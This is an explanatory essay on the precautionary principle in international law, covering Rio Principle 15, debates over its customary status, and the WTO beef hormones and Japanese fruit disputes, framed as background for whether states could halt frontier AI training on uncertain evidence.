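# The precautionary principle in international law as grounds for halting AI training on uncertain evidence

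## The precautionary principle and the question it raises for AI training

The precautionary principle is a rule of environmental law and policy that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against a threat of serious or irreversible harm. The idea comes from German air-pollution law of the 1960s and 1970s, and diplomats took it up in the 1980s. Its best-known wording is Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed at a United Nations conference in June 1992.

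Lawyers distinguish precaution from an older idea, prevention. A government that bans the discharge of a known poison is practising prevention, because the danger is not in dispute. According to de Sadeleer's *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law*, precaution applies when experts cannot yet prove that an activity causes the harm, or that the harm will happen at all.

The principle bears on artificial intelligence because developers discover much of what a model can do only after training it, through tests and use. Training is a long computation that sets the model's internal values from data. In frontier AI training, which produces models at least as capable as the most capable existing ones, earlier models are only a partial guide. Some governments, companies and campaigners now discuss halts, which are binding stops to an activity for a fixed term, until someone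 meets a condition, or indefinitely.

Industry leaders called for a six-month pause in AI development in an open letter of March 2023, but no pause followed (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025). *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the 2025 paper, cites a 2022 survey in which more than a third of the AI researchers who answered thought that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The survey records opinion rather than evidence about any particular model. Druzin and colleagues add that most experts who warn of human extinction do not call it likely, but hold that nobody knows the probability and so nobody can dismiss it. They infer that the precautionary principle already obliges states to regulate AI development. However, regulation can stop well short of a halt, and the inference depends on what the principle means and whether it binds states, which lawyers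 have disputed for more than thirty years.

### The wording of Principle 15

Almost every phrase in Principle 15 narrows the rule it sets out. In the first sentence, states agree to apply "the precautionary approach" widely, "according to their capabilities", to protect the environment. The second sentence contains the rule that, where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", "lack of full scientific certainty shall ...".

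The damage must be serious or irreversible, so grave harm counts even if nature could repair it within decades, but harm that is both minor and temporary does not. The drafters left open how probable the damage must be and how much evidence is needed to establish a threat. Some treaties set different thresholds. Parties to the 1992 OSPAR Convention, on the marine environment of the north-east Atlantic, must take precautions once there are "reasonable grounds for concern", and de Sadeleer points out that the feared harm need not be serious or irreversible.

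The phrase about certainty removes only one excuse for delay. Read literally, it still lets a government wait because action would cost jobs or money, a gap that Trouwborst notes in *Third Leg of the Tripod*, a chapter of his study of states' precautionary rights and duties. Principle 15 also literally forbids only postponement, but Trouwborst argues that it does not leave a government free never to act, because a ban on postponing action makes no sense unless the action is due. A South-East Atlantic fisheries convention concluded in 2001 makes this explicit with the words "postponing or failing to take". De Sadeleer lists several kinds of uncertainty, arising from scientific disciplines too undeveloped to explain cause and effect, systems with too many unpredictable variables, and data that are missing or out of date. More research can supply missing data, but it may never make a system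 with too many variables predictable, so a government that waits for certainty about such a system may never act.

"Cost-effective" was a late addition. European ministers had used nearly the same sentence in the Bergen Declaration of May 1990, but with only the word "measures", according to Environment Canada's *The Precautionary Principle in Environmental Policy*. The addition can be read as requiring governments to weigh costs against benefits before acting. David Driesen, quoted in Pedersen's *From Abundance to Indeterminacy* (2014), reads the similar phrase in the 1992 climate convention more narrowly, as telling governments to keep down the cost of reaching whatever target they have agreed. On Driesen's reading, a government can use cost to choose between two measures that would both work, but not to justify rejecting both.

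The reference to capabilities is consistent with two other principles in the declaration. In Principle 7, developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility, partly because of the technologies and money they have. Under Principle 11, standards that suit some countries may impose unwarranted economic and social costs on others, especially developing countries. A rich state with laboratories and inspectors must therefore take more precautions than a poor one, though the poor one must still take some.

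Both sentences concern only the environment, but they apply broadly within that field. Trouwborst contrasts Principle 15 with Principle 2, under which states must not damage the environment of other states or of areas beyond national jurisdiction. Principle 15 has no such limit, so it covers a lake that lies wholly inside one country. Lawyers disagree over whether the principle also covers non-environmental harm.

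American policy-makers prefer the term "precautionary approach", while European Union institutions prefer "precautionary principle". The word "principle" suggests a binding rule to a lawyer. De Sadeleer calls the dispute "a semantic squabble", and Pedersen also assumes that the two terms do not differ in substance. The Rio Declaration is not binding whichever term is used.

### From *Vorsorge* to Rio

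The German word *Vorsorge* means care taken in advance, which is broader than "precaution". Sonja Boehmer-Christiansen explains in *Interpreting the Precautionary Principle* (1994) that it belongs to a tradition of good household management, in which individuals, business and the state manage change together for the good of society and the natural world on which society depends. Germany's environment agency, the Umweltbundesamt, still takes the principle to include both action against environmental damage whose nature, extent, probability or cause is uncertain and care of water, soil and air for later generations. Principle 15 includes only the part about uncertainty. German legislators wrote *Vorsorge* into clean-air law in the 1960s and 1970s, and English versions of the idea first appeared in documents from 1982, according to Aronson's *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*.

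The UN General Assembly's *World Charter for Nature* (1982) is much stricter than Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration. It passed on 28 October by 111 votes to 1, with 18 abstentions, including Argentina and Brazil. Under paragraph 11(b), an "exhaustive examination" must precede activities likely to pose a significant risk to nature, and their proponents must show that the expected benefits outweigh the potential damage. Where the potential adverse effects are not fully understood, "the activities should not proceed". The Charter is a resolution, not a treaty, and uses the word "should", but under it, ignorance of the effects is clearly a reason to stop.

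Pollution in the North Sea gave governments a practical reason to return to precaution. According to de Sadeleer, scientists had collected abundant data on marine pollution but understood little of it, and the data caused much concern. Ministers invoked precaution at their North Sea conferences in Bremen (1984), London (1987) and The Hague (1990), and ministers in Africa and Asia adopted their own declarations in 1990. The principle gained universal recognition at Rio, in a text that omitted the Charter's strictest demands. Principle 15 does not require the proponent of an activity to prove anything, nor does it require the activity to stop.

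### Permission, duty and proof

Vecchione, in *Is It Possible to Provide Evidence of Insufficient Evidence?*, cites one count of fourteen interpretations of the precautionary principle and another of nineteen. Stone (2001), in *Is There a Precautionary Principle?*, found no agreement on what the principle means or where it applies. In practice, the versions differ mainly in whether they permit a government to act, require it to act, or make the proponent of an activity prove that it is safe.

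Suppose a paint manufacturer wants to discharge a new solvent into a lake. High doses of the solvent deformed fish embryos in laboratory tests. Nobody has measured its effect at the much lower concentration it would reach in the lake, and a proper study would take four years.

If precaution is a permission, the government may ban or limit the discharge now, and the manufacturer cannot defeat the ban merely by showing that the science is unfinished. The government may also let the discharge go ahead while the study runs. Trouwborst finds such a right in general international law wherever there are reasonable grounds for concern that significant environmental harm may occur. Sceptics object that the right adds nothing, because states could always take precautions on their own territory. Trouwborst answers that it matters when it conflicts with another state's legal entitlements, such as freedom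 of navigation or the right to trade. If the solvent were imported, the exporting country might have a treaty right to sell it, and the importing government would need more than its ordinary freedom to legislate in order to restrict it.

If precaution is a duty, the government must do something before the four years are up. It could order a ban, cap the volume, require a filter, or allow a small discharge with monitoring and a trigger for stopping it. Trouwborst holds that the right becomes an obligation when the feared harm is serious or irreversible. His evidence is largely the wording of the legal instruments he surveyed, where the verbs are nearly always "shall", "must" or "should". Only Article 5.7 of the WTO's agreement on food safety and on animal and plant health used permissive language. The duty leaves the choice of measure open. Vecchione makes the same point about policy in general,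 since governments that decide not to wait for complete science must still choose between protective measures and delaying the project. De Sadeleer's list of unanswered questions includes whether precaution means only moratoria or whether control and surveillance are enough, and how long the measures should last.

If the proponent bears the burden of proof, as in the Charter's version, the discharge may not begin until the manufacturer has shown that it is safe enough. This version differs most from the others when research is inconclusive. If the four-year study ends without a clear result, a government that is only permitted to act may go either way, and one with a duty to act must keep some measure in place. Under the proof version, the discharge may not go ahead, because nobody has shown that it is safe enough. A halt is therefore the ordinary outcome of the proof version, while the duty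 version leads to one only when a milder measure would not protect the lake.

The legal support for the proof version is doubtful. Pedersen cites Philippe Sands and Jacqueline Peel's textbook on the argument that precaution shifts the burden of proof, then notes that the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, rejected the argument in its 2010 judgment on pulp mills beside a river that Argentina and Uruguay share. States can still write a treaty that puts the burden on the proponent.

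### Treaty, custom or general principle

International law has no legislature, so a lawyer who claims that a rule binds states must identify its source. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that consent to it. Custom is general practice that states accept as law, and it binds even states that have signed no treaty. General principles are ideas so basic that legal systems share them or take them for granted. A tribunal is a body of judges or arbitrators, permanent or formed for one case, that applies law from these sources to decide disputes. A World Trade Organization (WTO) panel is a small group of experts that hears a single trade dispute before any appeal. An advisory opinion is an international court's non-binding answer to a legal question from an authorised body.

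Nobody disputes that the precautionary principle can be treaty law. According to De Sadeleer, some 60 multilateral treaties contain it, on matters from air pollution to waste. The strength of these provisions varies a great deal. Parties to the OSPAR Convention "shall apply the precautionary principle", whereas the negotiators of a 1990 convention on oil pollution only noted the importance of precautionary measures in the preamble, which helps readers interpret a treaty but imposes no duty. A treaty clause also binds only the parties to the treaty and covers only its subject.

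If the precautionary principle were customary international law, it would bind nearly every state, so the hardest argument is over whether it is. McIntyre and Mosedale (1997) argued early on that it is, in *The precautionary principle as a norm of customary international law*. Pedersen counts Sands and Peel among the prominent writers who agree. Trouwborst supplies the fullest evidence, from treaties, declarations, domestic laws and governments' arguments in court. He concludes that both the right and the duty to take precautions are custom, although states have only recently begun to take them out of a sense of duty. On his account, the custom binds every state except one that has persistently objected to it from the outset. The United States prefers the term "precautionary approach" to "precautionary principle", which may or may not amount to such an objection.

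The best-known sceptic is Daniel Bodansky, whose *Customary (And Not So Customary) International Environmental Law* (1995) begins from the orthodox definition of custom as regular behaviour that is accepted as law. He illustrates the two requirements with an example from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, in which an onlooker at a traffic light can predict that cars will stop on red, while a driver treats the red light as a signal to stop. Custom requires both the regularity the onlooker observes and the driver's attitude. A customary rule can tolerate some violations, but what states do must generally fit it. Bodansky then asks whether a Martian who watched states could infer the precautionary principle from their conduct. A Martian who did would expect governments to refrain from activities that might cause substantial, irreversible harm, even where the science is uncertain. Bodansky writes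 that a government lawyer who advised policy-makers on that basis would commit malpractice.

Bodansky's test may be too strict. By the same reasoning, he denies that the duty not to pollute a neighbouring state reflects real behaviour, since pollutants cross most borders continuously. Yet the ICJ has confirmed that duty as custom, along with the obligation to assess the cross-border environmental impact of projects, as Pedersen observes. Judges have evidently been willing to find custom in what states declare as well as in what they do, so Trouwborst's collection of texts counts for more than Bodansky would allow. Bodansky also wrote before states had produced much of the practice Trouwborst relies on.

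Pedersen criticises both camps, one for "precaution spotting" and the other for ignoring the difference between a rule and a standard. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard that drivers can meet in many ways. If precaution is a standard, uneven practice by states does not show that they reject it. But states could then meet it in many ways, which makes it a weak basis for insisting on one particular measure, such as a halt to AI training.

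International courts have been slower than scholars to recognise the precautionary principle as customary law. Some individual judges have gone further than the courts. Geoffrey Palmer, dissenting in 1995 when New Zealand tried to reopen its case against French nuclear testing, thought that precaution "may now be a principle of customary international law", and in 2006 Raúl Vinuesa, a judge in the pulp mills case, called it "a rule of law within general international law as it stands today". The ICJ as a whole had not explicitly recognised it as custom when Pedersen wrote in 2014. In the beef hormones dispute, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to decide whether it was custom, and in 2011 the judges who gave an advisory opinion on seabed mining described only a trend towards custom.

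The remaining route is to call precaution a general principle. De Sadeleer says it established itself as one within a decade, and Druzin and colleagues base their argument about AI on that status, combined with the right to life in human rights law. This route avoids the objection based on states' everyday conduct, which a general principle need not match so closely. But a principle that general gives a tribunal less to apply, because it does not specify which measure a state should take or when to lift it. Vecchione treats precaution as an established principle but reports no consensus on where it belongs among the sources of international law.

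Bodansky came to think that the dispute over legal status matters less than lawyers suppose. He argues that norms of uncertain legal force can still set the terms on which governments negotiate, and that scholars would do better to help turn them into treaties with concrete, enforceable duties.

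## The beef hormones dispute at the WTO

The WTO's Agreement on Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), which covers food safety and animal and plant health, contains the kind of concrete, enforceable duties that Bodansky wanted scholars to work towards. A member that loses exports to another member's unjustified health rule can bring a case, and can retaliate if it wins and the rule stays in place. One of the earliest disputes under the agreement, over a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, is still a leading authority on how much scientific support a government needs for a permanent ban.

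### The ban and the complaints

Many North American farmers give cattle hormones to make them put on weight faster. The European ban covered six of these hormones. Oestradiol-17β, progesterone and testosterone occur naturally in animals and people, while trenbolone acetate, zeranol and melengestrol acetate (MGA) are synthetic.

In July 1981 the European Economic Community prohibited giving hormonal substances to farm animals and selling meat from animals that had received them. According to the WTO Appellate Body's *EC Measures Concerning Meat and Meat Products (Hormones)* (1998), which settled the first round of the dispute, member states could at first still allow five of the six disputed hormones to promote growth while the Community examined their effects. Ministers ended that exception in December 1985, but the European Court of Justice annulled their directive on procedural grounds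 in February 1988. Two weeks later they adopted a substantively identical one. It barred hormone-treated meat from import and from trade between member states, so European farmers faced the same restriction as American ones.

The SPS Agreement took effect on 1 January 1995. Europe argued that the agreement's central duties did not cover older measures, but the Appellate Body held that they applied to any measure still in force. Under Article 2.2, members may not maintain a health measure "without sufficient scientific evidence", except as Article 5.7 allows. Article 5.1 requires them to base their measures on a risk assessment, which for food means evaluating the potential for additives, contaminants, toxins or disease-causing organisms to harm health. The agreement also encourages governments to follow the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international body that sets food standards. Codex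 had standards for five of the six hormones, on the condition that farmers followed good veterinary practice, but none for MGA.

The United States and Canada each brought a complaint, and the WTO set up two panels in 1996 with the same three members. The panels reported on 18 August 1997 that Europe had broken the agreement in three ways. It had no risk assessment that supported the ban, it had departed from the Codex standards without justification, and it had set arbitrarily different levels of protection against comparable hazards. Europe appealed to the Appellate Body, the WTO's standing tribunal for questions of law.

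On 16 January 1998 the Appellate Body reversed the panels' findings on Codex and on the different degrees of protection, but upheld their finding that no risk assessment supported the ban. It said that governments have a right to choose a stricter standard than Codex and need not defend that choice as an exception, though they must still comply with Article 5.1. It also found that the panels had wrongly expected Europe to prove its case from the start. The exporting countries first had to make an initial case that the ban lacked a risk assessment, and the Appellate Body was satisfied that they had done so. The *World Charter for Nature* would instead have placed the initial burden of proof on whoever wanted to use the hormones.

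### Precaution in the 1998 report

Europe expressly declined to rely on Article 5.7, which lets a government act provisionally on insufficient evidence if it meets four conditions, including that it review the measure within a reasonable time. It defended the ban as a permanent measure backed by a risk assessment, and used the precautionary principle to support that defence. According to the WTO Appellate Body, Europe argued that precaution was already customary law, or at least a general principle of law, and that it applied to assessing risks as well as responding to them. If so, a government could be cautious when scientists disagreed, and Article 5.1 would not require all scientists to agree on the possibility or size of the risk. The United States replied that precaution was an "approach" rather than a "principle" and was not custom. Canada conceded that it was an emerging principle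 of law.

The Appellate Body declined to choose between these positions, calling a ruling on the question "unnecessary, and probably imprudent". It observed that the principle, "at least outside the field of international environmental law, still awaits authoritative formulation". People who quote this sentence often omit the qualification about environmental law. The Appellate Body left open whether precaution had already become law in that field, but noted in a footnote that the ICJ had not identified it as a new norm in its 1997 judgment on a dam project shared by Hungary and Slovakia.

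The Appellate Body then held that, whatever precaution's status elsewhere, the SPS Agreement does not make it a ground for excusing measures that break the agreement's other rules. It found that Article 5.7 reflects the principle, as do the preamble and Article 3.3, which recognise that a government may choose more protection than international standards offer. It said that a panel deciding whether scientific evidence is sufficient should remember that responsible governments commonly act with prudence where harm to health may be irreversible, such as death. But a panel must still read the treaty's words in the ordinary way, so precaution did not override the duty to base a measure on a risk assessment.

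On this reading, precaution gives a government some latitude when a panel weighs its evidence, and Article 5.7 lets it act before the evidence is complete. Outside Article 5.7, precaution cannot replace a missing risk assessment. Europe had chosen not to invoke Article 5.7, so its case depended on what its studies showed about the hormones in meat.

### Minority opinion and the missing studies

The Appellate Body made the risk assessment requirement easier to meet than the panels had. The panels had read "potential" harm as a matter of "probability", but the Appellate Body held that the word refers only to possibility. A government need not show that a risk reaches any minimum size. It may consider factors that cannot be measured in a laboratory, because the assessment concerns people "in the real world where people live and work and die". It may also rely on an assessment by another government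 or an international organisation. Article 5.1 requires a rational relationship between the assessment and the measure, meaning that the assessment's results must reasonably support the measure.

Those results need not reflect the majority view. The Appellate Body accepted that most governments usually follow mainstream science, but held that equally responsible governments may act in good faith on "a divergent opinion coming from qualified and respected sources". Relying on such an opinion does not by itself break the link between the assessment and the measure, especially where the risk threatens life and seems imminent. Panels must decide case by case whether that link exists.

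Europe still lost, because its evidence was either favourable to the hormones or too general. It had submitted reports by its own scientific committees and by the Joint Expert Committee on Food Additives, run by two United Nations agencies, as well as papers by individual scientists. The studies that specifically examined the growth hormones, except MGA, concluded that their use was safe if farmers followed good practice. Europe's most alarming evidence came from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, whose 1987 monographs assessed whether whole categories of hormones could cause cancer. The Appellate Body agreed that the monographs showed a general risk of cancer, but found them relevant without being "sufficiently specific to the case at hand", because they did not address the cancer risk from residues in the meat of animals given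 hormones for growth.

Dr Lucier, one of the scientists the panels consulted, came closest to giving a minority opinion on meat itself. He estimated that about 110,000 of every million women then alive in the United States, Canada and Europe would get breast cancer. Perhaps several thousand of those cases would be related to oestrogens from outside the body, including those in eggs, plants, fungi and meat. By his estimate, one of the 110,000 would come from eating meat from cattle given oestrogen for growth as prescribed.

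The panels dismissed this as a statistical range of "0 to 1 in a million" rather than an identified risk. The Appellate Body took the number more seriously and calculated in a footnote that, if the estimate was realistic, up to 371 of the European Union's 371 million people could get cancer in this way. That calculation applies a rate for women to men as well, so Lucier's figure implies roughly half as many. Either number would be enough for many governments to act, and the judges had already held that a risk needs no minimum size. But they rejected the opinion because Lucier had not carried out or supervised studies of hormone residues in meat, and a single estimate without such work behind it could not outweigh the studies that had examined those residues.

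Europe's evidence on MGA was even weaker. No international standard existed for it, and none of Europe's studies showed how closely MGA resembled the hormones already studied or how its residues affected people who ate them. The United States and Canada said that they had assessed MGA but withheld the material as confidential. The Appellate Body found "an almost complete absence of evidence" and therefore held that the ban on MGA also lacked a risk assessment. If producers had been required to prove safety, the same lack of evidence would have kept MGA off the market.

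Europe also argued that farmers might misuse hormones, for instance by giving too much, and that inspectors might not catch them. The panels had excluded this kind of risk on the ground that it was a matter of policy rather than science. The Appellate Body called the exclusion a fundamental legal error, since the studies had found hormones safe only where farmers followed good practice. But the argument still failed because Europe had never assessed how often misuse occurred or how much harm it might do. One paper from a 1995 conference in Brussels offered a framework for studying the problem but did not apply it to the exporting countries or to Europe's own borders.

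The Appellate Body also agreed with the panels that theoretical uncertainty does not count as a risk under Article 5.1. This uncertainty always remains, because science can never be certain that a substance will never cause harm. A government that could rely on it could therefore ban any food. Lucier's estimate named a cause, an effect and a rate, so it was not theoretical in this sense. However, it was not backed by research on the specific hazard, which a government can commission.

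### Retaliation and the revised ban

Europe had until 13 May 1999 to comply. The day before the deadline, it told the WTO that it could not lift the ban, given the results it already had from a new risk assessment. Arbitrators put the yearly harm to meat exports at US$116.8 million for the United States and Can$11.3 million for Canada. On 26 July 1999 the WTO's Dispute Settlement Body authorised both countries to retaliate up to those amounts. Within a week each had imposed duties of 100 per cent on a range of European goods, according to *United States* (2008), the WTO Appellate Body's report on the second round of the dispute.

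Europe meanwhile paid for 17 studies of the six hormones, which a scientific committee of the European Commission reviewed in opinions of 1999, 2000 and 2002. The committee concluded that oestradiol-17β was a "complete carcinogen", meaning that it both starts tumours and makes them grow. It could not estimate the size of the risk from meat or define a safe dose for any of the hormones. It was most concerned about children before puberty. The 2002 opinion added that farmers frequently seemed to misplace or repeat hormone implants, creating a considerable risk that heavily contaminated meat would reach consumers. The committee found the data on the other five hormones inadequate to complete an assessment.

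A directive of 22 September 2003 followed this division. Europe made the ban on oestradiol permanent based on the new opinions, now relying on Article 5.1. It made the ban on the other five hormones provisional while it looked for better information, relying on Article 5.7, which it had declined to invoke in the first case.

Europe told the WTO that it had complied and that the retaliation should end. The United States and Canada refused to lift their duties, so Europe filed its own complaint. In March 2008 new panels found against both parts of the revised ban. They held that the committee's opinions were not a proper risk assessment of oestradiol, and that there was enough evidence to assess the other five hormones, which ruled out a provisional ban on them. Europe appealed again.

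### The 2008 test for minority science

In the report of 16 October 2008, which lawyers usually call *Continued Suspension*, the WTO Appellate Body spelled out what a panel must do when a government relies on a disputed scientific view. Its 1998 report had told panels to assess the facts objectively, neither repeating the government's investigation nor deferring to it totally. The new report turned this into steps. A panel must

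1. identify the scientific basis for the measure;
2. verify that this basis comes from a respected and qualified source and has the rigour of reputable science, by the standards of the relevant scientific community;
3. check that the government's reasoning from the evidence is objective and coherent;
4. decide whether the results of the assessment sufficiently warrant the measure.

The panel never asks whether the government's scientists are right. Their work must be something the wider scientific community would recognise as legitimate science, even if that community has not accepted their conclusions. The same limit applies to the experts the panel consults. They can say whether a study is sound and whether it supports the government's inference, but not whether they would have reached the same conclusion.

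The 2008 panels had gone further. They consulted six scientists, summarised their answers at length, and adopted either the majority view or the one they found most specific and best argued. For example, they relied on the agreement of three experts that oestradiol in treated meat posed no appreciable risk of cancer. The Appellate Body found that deciding this was not the task of the panels or their experts. It also found that relying on two of the six, Drs Boisseau and Boobis, had compromised the panels' independence, because both had taken part in the work of the international committee whose safety findings Europe was disputing.

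The Appellate Body found that the panels had paid too little attention to testimony favourable to Europe. Dr Cogliano told the panels that Europe believed no safe dose could be identified, while the North Americans believed meat residues fell below a safe dose. He called these "different assumptions" and said the evidence had demonstrated neither. Dr Guttenplan thought the evidence of actual harm was weak, since nobody had compared matched populations that ate treated and untreated meat, but he thought it reasonable to believe that harm was possible. The Appellate Body held that the panels had to explain why such answers did not support a government entitled to rely on a minority view.

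The Appellate Body upheld the requirement that a risk assessment be specific, but set limits on it. Europe still had to evaluate whether eating meat from treated cattle could contribute to the harm, because an abstract "risk of cancer" is meaningless unless it is tied to a cause, such as smoking. It did not have to prove that the harm would occur, or separate the effect of hormone residues in meat from that of oestrogen from other sources. It was enough for the residues to be one contributing factor. Nor did Europe have to test the hormones on people, which the Appellate Body said would be unethical where a substance may be toxic.

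The Appellate Body reversed the panels' finding on oestradiol but did not rule on whether the ban was lawful. The parties disagreed too much about the facts, and the panels had made too many errors, for it to finish the analysis on appeal. No WTO tribunal has ever decided whether Europe's new studies met the test.

### When settled evidence becomes insufficient

The provisional ban on the other five hormones was permissible under Article 5.7 only if the evidence was insufficient for an adequate risk assessment. The Appellate Body stressed that scientific controversy alone does not make evidence insufficient, because a government can often complete an assessment while scientists disagree. International experts had already assessed most of the five hormones and found them acceptable, so Europe had to show that evidence once sufficient for an assessment had become insufficient.

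The panels had required a "critical mass" of new evidence, enough to call into question the fundamental precepts of earlier knowledge. Europe objected that this excluded respectable minority views, and that a single study by qualified scientists might be enough if it was relevant to the risk. The United States answered that scientists had studied these hormones intensively for decades and that Europe itself had treated the evidence as sufficient in the first case. Canada defended the high threshold by arguing that if a respectable minority has produced science good enough to support a measure, enough evidence exists for a risk assessment, and the government should use Article 5.1 instead of Article 5.7.

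The Appellate Body rejected the critical-mass test as too inflexible, because it could imply that only a paradigm shift in the science would reopen the question. It held that a government may act provisionally once new evidence from a qualified and respected source casts doubt on whether the existing evidence still allows a sufficiently objective assessment of the risk. An international safety finding carries weight but is not conclusive, partly because a government that wants more protection may need to ask questions that the international experts did not. The ruling answers part of Canada's argument, since a new study can be strong enough to cast doubt on an old assessment but too limited to support a new one. The Appellate Body again reversed the panels without deciding whether Europe's ban satisfied Article 5.7.

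### The settlement

The 2008 report left the retaliation in place and recommended that the parties take the remaining disagreement to a compliance panel, but they negotiated instead. Under a memorandum of May 2009, Europe opened a duty-free import quota for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received growth hormones, and the United States reduced its retaliatory duties, then ended them in 2011. Canada reached a similar agreement that year. American exporters later complained that other countries were filling the quota, and a 2019 agreement reserved a growing share of it for them. Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef throughout.

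Europe thus kept its ban more through bargaining than through scientific proof. It endured about a decade of trade retaliation and then gave the complaining countries more access to its market. A smaller economy might have had to drop its ban after the 1998 report, whatever its citizens thought of the risk.

### Too strict or too loose

Europe complained that the test was too strict. In its 1997 appeal it asked for a "reasonableness" standard, under which panels would accept any scientifically plausible inference by a government. In 2008 it argued that the demand for specificity was a pretext for panels to decide what the correct science was. Vern Walker raised a similar concern in *Keeping the WTO from Becoming the "World Trans-science Organization"* (1998). He argued that when evidence runs out, risk assessors must choose how to fill the gaps, for example by assuming that a substance harmful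 at high doses is also harmful at low ones. These are partly policy choices, which he thought panels should leave to governments. Cogliano's testimony about the safe dose illustrates this, because each side's position depended on an assumption that the data could not confirm.

The opposite complaint is that almost any government can find a qualified scientist who dissents. The United States and Canada resisted Europe's proposal that any "reasonable scientific basis" should be enough, and defended the panels' freedom to decide which experts were more credible. If reviewers cannot ask whether a minority is right, they may have to accept a ban that most specialists consider pointless, at exporters' expense. A rich government can also fund the research it needs, as Europe did with its 17 studies. Requiring rigour gives some protection, since paid research must still survive scrutiny by other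 scientists, but it does not reveal whether a government has funded sound studies only of the hazards it already wants to regulate.

Alan Sykes doubted that any test could satisfy both sides. In *Domestic Regulation, Sovereignty, and Scientific Evidence Requirements* (2002), he argued that when the science is seriously uncertain, a tribunal that insists on real evidence takes away a government's power to decide how much risk to tolerate, while one that defers to the government makes the evidence requirement meaningless. The 2008 test eases this problem by limiting reviewers to the quality of the science and its link to the measure, but they must still judge how directly a study has to address the hazard before it counts, which was the judgment that decided the case in 1998.

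The rulings imply that a government may impose a lasting ban based on a minority scientific view if qualified scientists have done rigorous work that addresses the particular hazard and reasonably supports the ban. The government does not have to show that the harm is probable or large, but general evidence about a class of substances is not enough, and neither is the mere possibility of harm.

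## Temporary bans under Article 5.7 of the SPS Agreement

The hormones dispute left open how the conditions of Article 5.7 apply to an actual ban. Japan invoked the provision in two disputes with the United States over fruit. Korea later invoked it when Japan challenged Korea's restrictions on Japanese food, imposed after the Fukushima nuclear accident. Neither government persuaded a WTO tribunal that any of its measures met all the conditions.

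### The text and its conditions

Under Article 5.7, a member "may provisionally adopt" measures "on the basis of available pertinent information" where "relevant scientific evidence is insufficient". That information can come from international organisations and from measures that other members apply. The member must seek "the additional information necessary for a more objective assessment of risk" and review the measure "within a reasonable period of time".

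WTO tribunals divide this text into four conditions:

- the relevant scientific evidence is insufficient;
- the measure rests on the pertinent information available;
- the government seeks the further information it needs for a more objective risk assessment;
- the government reviews the measure within a reasonable time.

The WTO Appellate Body held in February 1999, in the first of the Japanese cases, that a measure breaches Article 5.7 if it fails any one of the article's conditions. It described the provision as a "qualified exemption" from the requirement of sufficient evidence in Article 2.2.

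The last two conditions make the measure temporary, although Article 5.7 sets no expiry date. The reasonable time for review depends on the circumstances, including how hard the missing information is to obtain. A government may choose its research methods, and its research does not have to succeed, but it must bear on the risk that the measure addresses.

### Japan's tests for every variety of fruit

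Japan barred eight kinds of fresh fruit and nuts from the United States and other countries where the codling moth lives, because the insect was not known to occur in Japan. Exporters could get the ban lifted for their products by showing that fumigation with methyl bromide, sometimes combined with cold storage, killed all the moths. Under guidelines from 1987, they had to show this separately for each variety, so a successful test on one variety of apple did not allow imports of another.

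The United States argued that a single test for each product was enough. Neither side had much evidence. Dr Ducom, an expert who advised the panel, said that many experiments had found no differences between varieties, but a few had. In each of those few, a confirmatory test had shown that the treatment still worked well enough. But he thought the American assumption that one treatment would suit all varieties, including future ones, was no more scientific than Japan's. He regretted that nobody had set up a research programme to settle the question.

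The panel never decided whether the evidence was insufficient. It found that Japan had neither sought the right information nor reviewed the rule in time, which was enough to defeat the defence. Japan argued that a government was exempt from Article 2.2 as soon as it satisfied the first sentence of Article 5.7. The Appellate Body disagreed, because Article 2.2 refers to the whole of Article 5.7, and the words "in such circumstances" join Article 5.7's two sentences.

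Japan had collected some information, but none of it addressed whether differences between varieties changed how well the treatment worked, which was the only reason for testing each variety. The panel found that the necessary data would have been relatively easy to collect. Japan's duty to review the rule had begun only when the SPS Agreement took effect in January 1995, less than four years before the panel reported, but the Appellate Body agreed that Japan had already taken too long.

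The lack of research also weakened the United States' case. It claimed that testing by product would protect Japan equally well with less harm to trade, but the panel was not convinced the evidence showed this. Japan still lost because its rule lacked sufficient evidence for apples, cherries, nectarines and walnuts, and Article 5.7 did not excuse it.

### Fire blight and American apples

The second dispute concerned fire blight, a bacterial disease of apples, pears and several garden plants. Infected fruit oozes bacteria, which wind, rain, insects and birds carry to open flowers. Growers first reported the disease in New York State in 1793, and it later spread to New Zealand, Britain, Egypt and much of Europe. Japan said it had never had fire blight, and the United States accepted this for the purposes of the case.

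Japan admitted American apples only from orchards free of fire blight. Inspectors had to check each orchard three times a year, and a single case within the 500-metre buffer zone around an orchard disqualified it. Exporters also had to treat the harvested fruit with chlorine. The United States said it exported only mature apples without symptoms, and that these did not spread the disease.

Japan's main defence was that the evidence was sufficient to support these rules. Its fallback argument was that the evidence was insufficient and Article 5.7 applied. According to Prevost (2005), this was the first case to address the condition that evidence be insufficient, which she calls the "trigger" for Article 5.7.

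*Japan* (2003), the WTO Appellate Body's report on the dispute, upheld the panel's reasons for rejecting both defences. The panel had first defined the question narrowly, as the risk that apple fruit would transmit fire blight. Scientists and growers had accumulated 200 years of studies and practical experience of the disease. Much of this evidence was high quality and indicated that the risk from apple fruit was negligible, and the panel's expert advisers expressed "strong and increasing confidence" in it.

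Japan then asked more narrowly whether bacteria could live inside mature apples, and whether they could complete every step from an imported apple to a Japanese orchard. The panel found that a large volume of research covered these questions too, and Japan did not persuade the panel that the research was inconclusive.

The Appellate Body held that evidence is insufficient under Article 5.7 only if it does not allow an adequate risk assessment, whether quantitative or qualitative. For fire blight, the assessment had to evaluate how likely the disease was to enter, establish itself or spread in Japan. Existing research allowed this, so Japan could not rely on Article 5.7.

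Because the evidence pointed to a negligible risk, the panel found Japan's rules "clearly disproportionate" and in breach of Article 2.2. The quality of the same evidence also ruled out the exemption under Article 5.7. Abundant evidence that apples were dangerous would have ruled it out too, but Japan would not have needed it, because that evidence would have supported its rules under Article 2.2.

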